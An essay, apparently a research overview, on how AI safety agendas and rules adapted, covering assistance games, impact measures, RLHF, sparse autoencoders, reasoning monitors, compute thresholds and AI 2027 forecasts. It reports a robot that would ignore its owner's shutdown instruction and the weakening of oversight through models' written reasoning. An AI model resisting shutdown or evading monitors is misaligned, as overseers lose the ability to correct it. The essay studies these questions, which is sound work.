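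Suppose a household robot could throw away a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would be pleased, which it values at +10, and a 40% chance that the owner would be upset, which it values at −10. If it throws them away without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and the owner answers correctly, it throws them away only when the owner would be pleased, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by asking, and for the same reason it should let the owner switch it off.

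This result depends on how well the robot thinks people know what they want. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability p, asking is worth 6 − 10p. When p exceeds 0.4, asking is worth less than 2, and the robot prefers to ignore the owner. Ryan Carey's 2017 MIRI paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming error in the robot's assumptions could also make it ignore a shutdown instruction.

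The theory describes a machine that assigns a probability to each possible human preference and plans accordingly. Language models have no obvious component that does this. Developers usually train them on people's ratings of their answers, which teaches them something about preferences but doesn't require them to represent uncertainty about them. A language model may ask a clarifying question, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will ask one when it should.

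Work on assistance games continued on a small scale. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley used neural networks to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant had to work out which of more than 10^400 possible structures the person wanted, and it reduced the number of actions people needed. The researchers kept the original idea but changed the methods used to implement it, and they presented the result as an alternative to training on human ratings. Building a house in Minecraft is much simpler than most of what people ask language models to do.

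### Impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than a task requires. It is meant to spare designers from listing everything a machine shouldn't damage. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room and loses 1 point for each extra step. It would break a vase on the direct route, and going around takes two extra steps. The robot scores 10 if it breaks the vase and 8 if it doesn't, so it breaks the vase. With a penalty of 5 for any change it can't undo, the scores become 5 and 8, and the robot goes around.

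Someone had to choose the size of the penalty, even though nobody had to mention the vase. With a penalty of 1 point, the robot would still break the vase. If the penalty were very large and covered trivial changes such as wearing down the carpet, the robot would not move at all.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a change. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it may try to stop people from moving things. If it compares the room with what would have happened without the robot, it may undo its own good work. For example, a robot that cured a patient might then let the patient die, because the patient would have died without it.

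Researchers found partial solutions. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalised a machine when its actions left it unable to reach situations it could otherwise have reached. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised changes in the machine's ability to achieve a set of other goals, and in 2020 used neural networks to apply this method in a fairly complex video game.

These measures suited machines that learn by trial and error in a small world with a numerical reward, from which designers can subtract a penalty. The impact of a chatbot's answer is hard to determine, since most of it depends on what the reader does next. Language models also have a lot of common sense. If someone asks one to plan a route across a room, it will probably avoid the vase without a special penalty.

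Side effects became a practical concern again when companies began letting language models operate computers, where they can delete files or send emails. Developers have mostly relied on permissions, instructions and further training to prevent such damage, and formal impact measures have had little influence. Turner, who had helped to create the older agenda, adapted by moving to research on the inner workings of language models, including ways to steer them by altering their internal activity.

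### Whether language models refuted the early argument about values

Many early arguments for these agendas began with the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building. The machine might blow up the building, which would get her out but kill her. Adding "alive" to the wish would rule out that result but still allow other terrible ones, because people care about so many things.

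Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post, that language models had largely solved this problem. GPT-4's answers reflect that someone who wants their mother rescued doesn't want her blown up. It can judge whether an outcome is good about as well as an ordinary person can, and developers can use its judgements to evaluate another system's plans. Barnett concluded that MIRI's leaders should have become more optimistic, because a problem they had considered hard had turned out to be fairly easy. He did not claim that they had expected AI never to understand human values, or that alignment was solved.

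Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that the hard part was making a machine care about human values, not making it understand them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to know what people want, just as a con artist knows what a victim wants. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made the same argument in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Barnett can answer that developers could train a machine to care by using the model's knowledge as the standard. But ordinary human judgement may not be good enough to serve as that standard. Suppose a judge approves only one bad plan in a million. A powerful system that considers a billion bad plans will find about a thousand that the judge approves, and some of them may score higher than any good plan.

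MIRI's documents give each side some support. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes the 2014 agenda as saying that "beneficial behavior" is hard to specify concretely. The 2016 fundraising appeal says that teaching AI every detail of human values would take an "enormous, multi-generational" effort. Taylor and colleagues named the choice of objective as one of the two main technical obstacles. This suggests that MIRI considered specification a large part of the problem.

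But the 2014 agenda concludes that researchers need machines that reliably learn "what to value", which is more than learning what people value. Soares's 2018 comparison with evolution also concerns machines that end up with the wrong goals, regardless of what they understand. Barnett seems right that language models removed one reason for pessimism, though MIRI's defenders also seem right that there were others. The dispute would have been easier to settle if MIRI had separated the two problems from the start and said how much of its pessimism depended on each.

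Some researchers who work on language models take a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of alignment have proved easier than people feared, but it quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike as saying the field is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

### The case for keeping agent foundations going

Soares defended theoretical work as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by intuition and recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed these phenomena in a few equations that other scientists could build on. Soares hoped MIRI could do the same for concepts such as "optimisation", so that the developers of AGI would at least understand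 the problem they faced.

If such understanding takes decades, a field that drops the work whenever AGI seems close will never reach it. Because of survivorship bias, famous cases like Maxwell's can't show how often this kind of research succeeds. Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI.

MIRI's new strategy strengthens the case for theory in one respect, which a commenter on its 2024 newsletter pointed out. The purpose of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time, so the commenter asked why MIRI would stop supporting research that people would then need. Another participant replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. A third had drafted an open letter against the agent foundations team's departure,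 partly because AI might soon be able to speed up such research. After talking to the team, this commenter decided it would be better off independent than in an organisation that had lost faith in its work.

AI has since become good at proving theorems, as the complexity theorists found in October 2026. This could make agent foundations more productive, because much of it is mathematics. But the complexity theorists already had precise questions for AI to answer, whereas much of the difficulty in agent foundations is finding the right questions.

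New money is also going into neglected approaches. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) describes Sequent, a nonprofit that researchers from UK AISI and the alignment theory group Timaeus founded because they thought alignment was "not on track". It plans to pursue several under-resourced ideas that could increase confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI. Its founders had not spent their careers at MIRI, which suggests that alignment theory also interests people who hadn't already worked on agent foundations.

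### Wentworth's charge that the field chose easier problems

John Wentworth, a researcher who favours theoretical work, thinks most of the AI safety field has moved in the wrong direction. His post *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares its researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. He means that most of them work on problems where they can make progress, whether or not the answers would help to control a superintelligence.

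Wentworth thinks this happens mainly through selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets some modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Neither acted foolishly, but the field now has one more person working on easy problems and one fewer on hard ones.

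The effect can be large. Suppose 50 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 20% of those on easy problems leave, compared with 60% of those on hard ones. After two years, 32 people remain on the easy problems and 8 on the hard ones, so the share working on easy problems has risen from 50% to 80%.

Wentworth adds that newcomers flinch from the hardest questions and then find reasons to work on something else. AI companies also prefer theories of safety that allow them to keep building AI. He blames much of the problem on recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which he thinks attract students without enough technical training. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of someone with a physics PhD, and have them form a largely separate community.

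MIRI's history fits part of this account. Like Alice, it worked on a hard problem, decided it was getting nowhere and moved into governance. But it also cut its machine-learning agenda because the work seemed less tractable, even though most people would now call machine learning the more fashionable choice. So a preference for tractable problems doesn't always lead researchers towards machine learning, because what seems tractable depends on their skills.

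The post takes its central claim for granted. Wentworth says he is not trying to convince people who disagree with him that their work is useless, and he links to other posts for those arguments. He also accepts that under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

A reviewer on LessWrong argues that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because a problem's importance matters little if nobody can make progress on it. The reviewer adds that most work in any field is poor, and that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Even people involved in ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praises, disagreed about the post.

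Another reviewer found much of it insightful, including the criticism of recruitment, but doubted that researchers have to confront the central problem directly. The reviewer thought that people with good judgement can do excellent work by following their curiosity and trying to understand AI scientifically. That would be a reason to value some research on neural networks even if nobody can yet say how it would help to control a superintelligence.

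## Organisations' own records: agendas designed around neural networks and language models

Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, thought safety researchers should start from the methods AI developers already used. In November 2016 he described "prosaic" AGI as a system that can do what people do but whose construction reveals nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He argued that alignment research should probably focus most on this possibility.

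### What Christiano bet on

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and argued that the work was worth doing even at those odds, so his case didn't depend on prosaic AGI being the most likely outcome.

One reason was timing. If AGI arrived soon, it would more probably resemble existing systems. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. If there is a 10% chance of prosaic AGI within 15 years and a 90% chance of something different after that, research that helps only in the first case is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, while research that helps only in the second is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first case would then deserve slightly more attention, despite being much less likely.

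He also thought researchers could begin without knowing the details. If they assume the most likely design, and it has a 25% chance of being the right one, then knowing the design in advance would make their research at most four times as productive. He expected many of the same problems to arise even if developers used a different design. MIRI's leaders thought nobody could align such systems without understanding intelligence much better. Christiano replied that strong evidence for this would be valuable too, because it might persuade developers to cooperate or try another approach.

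Later progress supported his bet on architecture. Even Richard Ngo (2026), a harsh critic of what followed, accepts in *What just happened?* that AI is now much closer to AGI and that developers made this progress without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

Christiano expected developers to train prosaic AGI mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Language models instead learned most of what they know by predicting text, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. The agenda survived because it applied to almost any system that learns. The success of language models doesn't show whether researchers can use it to align much more capable systems.

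### From safety research to ChatGPT

At OpenAI, Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. A planned later step was "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide which one is right.

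RLHF also made language models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which came out in 2022 and drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe thus did a lot to make it more powerful.

In Ngo's account, one person changed DeepMind's assumption about AI architecture. Around 2018, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed it would need some kind of body, so they trained systems to control characters in virtual worlds. The company paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Then Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback, moved to DeepMind and argued that language was enough, because it already contains what people have learned from the physical world. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model.

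At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to build larger language models, arguing partly that safety researchers needed capable models to study. He later co-founded Anthropic, whose first paper presented training a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd, because such assistants barely existed and Anthropic was creating one to have something to align.

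Some safety researchers also argued that faster progress now would make later progress safer. If developers leave easy improvements unused, somebody may make them all at once later, and AI's abilities could jump suddenly. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whatever they were working on, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness. If every kind of progress is worth speeding up, nothing remains to slow AI down later. A commenter replied that a rapid acceleration that starts earlier has fewer chips to run on and so goes more slowly. That seems right, but starting earlier also leaves less time to prepare.

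Ngo's main complaint is that people could justify almost any project by its indirect effects and seldom checked later whether they had been right. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He wants researchers to state the beliefs behind a big decision, then say publicly when one proves false. That would make it much easier to tell whether an agenda had adapted.

### The defence

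Christiano still defends his work on RLHF. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails, and that few people in machine learning would worry about the limits of RLHF if nobody had built it. He also thinks others would have developed it anyway, and guesses that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

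In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed this. He considered RLHF the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become. The two men were closer than their opening statements suggested. By the end of the exchange, Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16.

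Some experimental evidence suggests that RLHF mattered. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from an ordinary version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because RLHF trained the smaller model to produce answers that the people judging it would like. It also can't show how soon another company would have used the same method.

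Christiano did concede one mistake, which was to expect debate and similar methods to start working with fairly small language models. They needed models about 100 times larger. In hindsight, he could have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on something better suited to small models. He also thought critics had a stronger case against safety researchers helping to train language models at all.

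Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise advanced AI, replied to Ngo that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. He agreed that if those choices had made things worse, he should act differently. But he wanted a fuller account of the benefits, such as models that can help with safety research. He also thought some acceleration was unavoidable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults.

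Ngo answered that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. If he is right, his history shows who built these systems and how they justified it, but not whether the world would be safer if they had refused. It also relies partly on memory and inference. He withdrew one criticism of Amodei after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had held back an important paper for about six months.

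In another reply, Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, explains how success could lock in a field without anyone reasoning badly. He writes that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but kept them private and worked on theory. Groups get no credit for papers they choose not to write, and for several years his group struggled to keep staff and raise money, although its funding improved in 2026. If it had published the ideas, it might have grown. The selection effect that Wentworth describes can therefore favour safety research that also improves products.

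### Splitting a network's activity into features

Prosaic alignment is broad enough to survive many changes in how developers build AI, but some agendas within it rely on much more specific features of current systems. One uses sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to show what a neural network represents.

At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns, or "features", from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the network reproduces the original activity accurately, with a penalty on the total strength of the features it uses.

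Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first pattern at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or only the third at strength 5. Both options reproduce the activity exactly, but the penalty is lower for the third pattern alone because the total strength is 5 rather than 7. If that pattern mostly appears when the model processes text about contracts and courts, researchers might label it "law".

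The method assumes that a model combines a few concepts at a time and that people can understand them. If the model doesn't work this way, an autoencoder will still produce a dictionary, but the entries may not correspond to anything the model uses.

In April 2024 the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team then tested whether the method was useful for a practical task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

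Smith and colleagues compared methods for recognising when a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. The simplest, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The other probes used only features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 others, including harmless requests that looked dangerous and harmful ones disguised in unfamiliar ways.

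They had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on the unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. But the ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't learn the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

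Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original. This probe too did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder seemed to be discarding information that the task needed.

The method's one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the ordinary probe too, making the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

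Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed direction because of this result alone, since it came from a single task. But other groups had also found that simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders. The team therefore gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had probably invested too much in them.

Researchers had received little warning from the field's usual measures. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained networks. A rising score on such a measure was therefore weak evidence that researchers were finding the concepts a model had learned.

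Others remained optimistic about interpretability as a whole. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that Amodei called for more of it a month after the DeepMind announcement and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. His optimism is compatible with the negative results, since sparse autoencoders are only one way of looking inside a network.

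By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had also changed its broader aim. It says it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, partly because progress had been disappointing and partly because more capable models had made new questions testable. The team now picks a problem that matters for AGI safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research at Anthropic in which a simple way of altering a model's activity worked better than more complex ones.

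This adaptation required fairly little change in skills. The team reports that its members' experience transferred well to the new problems, and they still study the inner workings of the same kind of network. Google DeepMind also continued to support the old tool by releasing Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for other researchers.

### Reading a model's reasoning

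Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can check these steps, or have another model check them, for signs that the model intends to do something wrong. Safety plans that use these checks depend on models doing their important reasoning in words and on the words reflecting it faithfully.

In 2026, OpenAI researchers found that this assumption was weakening, as did Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. UK AISI had published a warning in May about the loss of such oversight, and then checked the conditions behind that warning whenever it tested a new model before release. So researchers wrote down this assumption early and began watching for signs that it was failing, which few of the groups in the historical cases did.

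It is too soon to say whether people and money will move. Developers have good reason to keep reading models' reasoning while it is informative, since doing so takes few resources and a temporary safeguard is better than none. Lock-in would be more plausible if they kept relying on this method after it stopped working because they had built their procedures around it and prepared no alternative.

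### Laws that count training operations

Lawmakers also made an assumption about architecture when they used computing power to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law passed that September.

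Training computation is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The trigger works less well if a model can gain much of its ability from extra computation during use.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, or weights, and learns from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Training this model would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold.

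Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer needs about 10^14 operations. Writing 500,000 tokens of reasoning first raises that to about 10^17, a thousand times as many. The extra reasoning may make the model far better at mathematics or programming, but its training total is still 9 × 10^24, so under the threshold it counts as equally capable with or without that reasoning.

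Analysts recognised that training computation was an imperfect measure. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift towards using more computation when models are run could undermine rules based on training computation.

The laws leave some room for adjustment. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, for example because the model has very many users. California's law counts later rounds of training towards the total and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

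California chose a threshold based on training computation a year after OpenAI had released its first model designed to reason at length. Lock-in may have played a part, since officials and companies already knew how to count training operations. But a lawmaker with no history in the subject might have made the same choice, because nobody can know before a model's release how much computation its users will devote to each question, and testing every model's abilities costs more than counting operations. A crude threshold can be the best filter available as long as officials don't treat models below it as safe.

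### How soon a new architecture might arrive

These agendas and rules would face a bigger test if developers replaced the current design altogether. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a new approach could arrive soon, so sceptics who think language models can't lead to AGI are wrong to infer that it must be far away.

The essay uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the design developers use to build language models, dates from 2017, so it has lasted nine years. The rule gives an even chance of a comparable advance within the next nine years and a 25% chance within the next three.

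The 25% comes from treating today as a random moment in the transformer's period of dominance, which gives a one in four chance that today falls in the last quarter of that period. If it does, the nine years so far are at least three-quarters of the total, so the total is at most 12 years and at most three remain. In general, if an approach has lasted T years, the chance that something displaces it within t more is 1 − T/(T + t). Here that is 1 − 9/(9 + 3) = 25%.

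The essay dates deep learning as a whole to 2010, and the same formula gives it a 25% chance of ending within about five years. The longer an approach has lasted, the lower its chance of ending in any given year.

The formula assumes that nothing else is known about when the approach will end, but a good deal is known. The number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, and AI now helps with research. According to the essay, new approaches should therefore come sooner than the formula predicts, but the leading companies won't risk much on alternatives while larger language models keep improving. That would delay a replacement, at least until progress stalls. Shah and colleagues describe a similar effect in Google DeepMind's safety plan.

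The answer also depends on which advance the count starts from. If it starts from the chatbot trained with human feedback, which the essay dates to 2022, the approach has lasted only four years and the 25% point is 16 months away. The rule can also predict badly. The essay dates the multi-layer neural network to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. In 2009 the formula would have given only an 11% chance of a comparable advance within five years, and one came the next year. A single miss doesn't refute a probability, but it shows how little information the rule contains about any particular technology.

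A new architecture wouldn't necessarily bring AGI either. If there is a 25% chance of a major advance within three years and a 50% chance that it is the one AGI needs, the chance of the right advance in that time is 12.5%. Developers would then have to scale it up. According to the essay, this should go quickly because companies have already built the necessary data centres. The argument shows that "AGI needs a new approach" is a poor reason to ignore the next ten years, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

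A new design would affect some agendas more than others. Learning from human feedback could carry over to almost any system that learns. Researchers could try sparse autoencoders on any neural network, though they would have to check again whether the features meant anything. Reading a model's reasoning would be useless if the new system didn't reason in words. A training threshold would make little sense for a system that kept learning after release, because its training would never end.

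### Whether frequent experiments explain the speed

The DeepMind team changed its priorities within a year of making sparse autoencoders its main goal. MIRI took almost four years to conclude that its search for an alternative to gradient descent had largely failed.

| Agenda or rule | Early commitment | Sign of trouble | Response so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind team's main goal in April 2024 | Poor results on a practical task by March 2025 | Lower priority at once, and a broader change of aim by December 2025 |
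| Debate and similar methods | Christiano's planned next step from 2017 | They needed much larger models than he expected | RLHF spread, while Christiano left OpenAI for theoretical work in 2021 |
| Reading written reasoning | Common once models wrote out their reasoning | Warning in May 2026, then test results by December | Too early to judge |
| Training thresholds | US order in 2023 and EU law in 2024 | Models that reason at length, from late 2024 | California chose a similar threshold in 2025, with yearly reviews |

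An obvious explanation for the difference is that the DeepMind team could run quick experiments. It could train a probe, test it on thousands of examples and see which method did better. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI and had no comparable test. Lawmakers get even less feedback, because a badly chosen threshold may cause no visible harm for years.

The frequency of experiments can't be the whole explanation, though. Researchers had been running experiments on sparse autoencoders, but many of these measured how accurately the autoencoder reproduced a model's activity or how easy its features were to label. Those results could improve steadily even if the method was useless for anything else. The team learned more from a test with a clear right answer and a simple alternative that might do better. The complexity theorists ran no experiments of this kind, yet some proposed replacements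 for the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days after a proof refuted it, because the proof left them nothing to argue about.

The difficulty of changing direction also matters. Smith and colleagues could take up other interpretability problems with the same employer, models and skills. MIRI's leaders had to give up technical research as their main activity, and some of their staff left. Even if both groups had received equally clear evidence at the same time, the DeepMind team would probably have changed direction first.

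Frequent experiments may also tie researchers more closely to the paradigm that makes those experiments possible. Researchers get results fastest from systems that already exist, and a method that makes those systems more helpful attracts users and money as well as citations. RLHF easily succeeded by these measures. Christiano had hoped it would lead to ways of supervising systems that outperform people, but customers' ratings of a chatbot can't show whether it has.

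## Forecast records: plans tied to a date

Forecasters who publish a date and keep revising it leave a record of when their expectations changed. One of the fullest records in AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In it, AI systems become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and in one of the two endings AI kills everyone.

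### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. The median forecast of his co-author, Eli Lifland, moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both forecasts had therefore shifted by decades before the scenario made the two men well known, and the later changes are small by comparison.

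| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

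The milestone changes partway down the table, so only rows with the same milestone are comparable:

- AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

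In April 2025 the group also forecast a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat higher standard than an automated coder. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, by forecasters who had worked on the original timelines, combines the two sets of figures in one chart. In that chart, Lifland's median appears to slip from 2030 to early 2032. The real change was probably larger, because the 2032 figure is for the automated coder, which is the easier milestone.

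The authors also changed the assumptions behind their dates. Until August 2026 they had not settled whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and AI Futures Project says some authors had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. All the authors now forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible.

### Why the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model in December that put full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old one had. Most of the shift came from better modeling of how AI would automate AI research, and less came from new evidence about AI's progress. Lifland's forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model. He had predicted a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the old model's date of December 2028.

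The move back towards earlier dates had more to do with evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", or how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks on which the model succeeds 50% of the time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him.

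Suppose the horizon still has to double ten times. This takes 55 months at 5.5 months per doubling, and 40 months at 4. Reducing the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months. In this example, 15 of the 21 months saved come from a faster measured trend and six from a new opinion about how much ability is enough, but the published median combines the two.

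Ajeya Cotra of METR was also too cautious. In January 2026, she predicted that the best model's time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test such models.

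That made the time horizon an unreliable basis for a forecast, and in August the AI Futures Project added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, as corrected surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is November 2027. In the fuller model, the doubling time can shorten as AI does more of the work. Kokotajlo combined that model with the other methods to reach his overall median.

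The largest surprise came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by then below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier.

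Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt a later step, in which an AI that is excellent at AI research becomes excellent at everything else. They think this will require data from other fields that is slow to collect, and the report contains no evidence about that. This is a good objection to forecasts of general superintelligence in 2027, to which the authors gave chances of between 35% and 65%, but a much weaker objection to the forecast about AI research.

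### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one, but readers often took it to mean that AGI would probably arrive that year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 35%. The cumulative chance passes 50% during 2028, which is the median year.

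Forecasts about AI are usually lopsided, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take many decades. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for an automated coder had a median of January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, says Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures they thought possible. The work already done therefore played a small part in setting the public date, which the group then had to spend months explaining.

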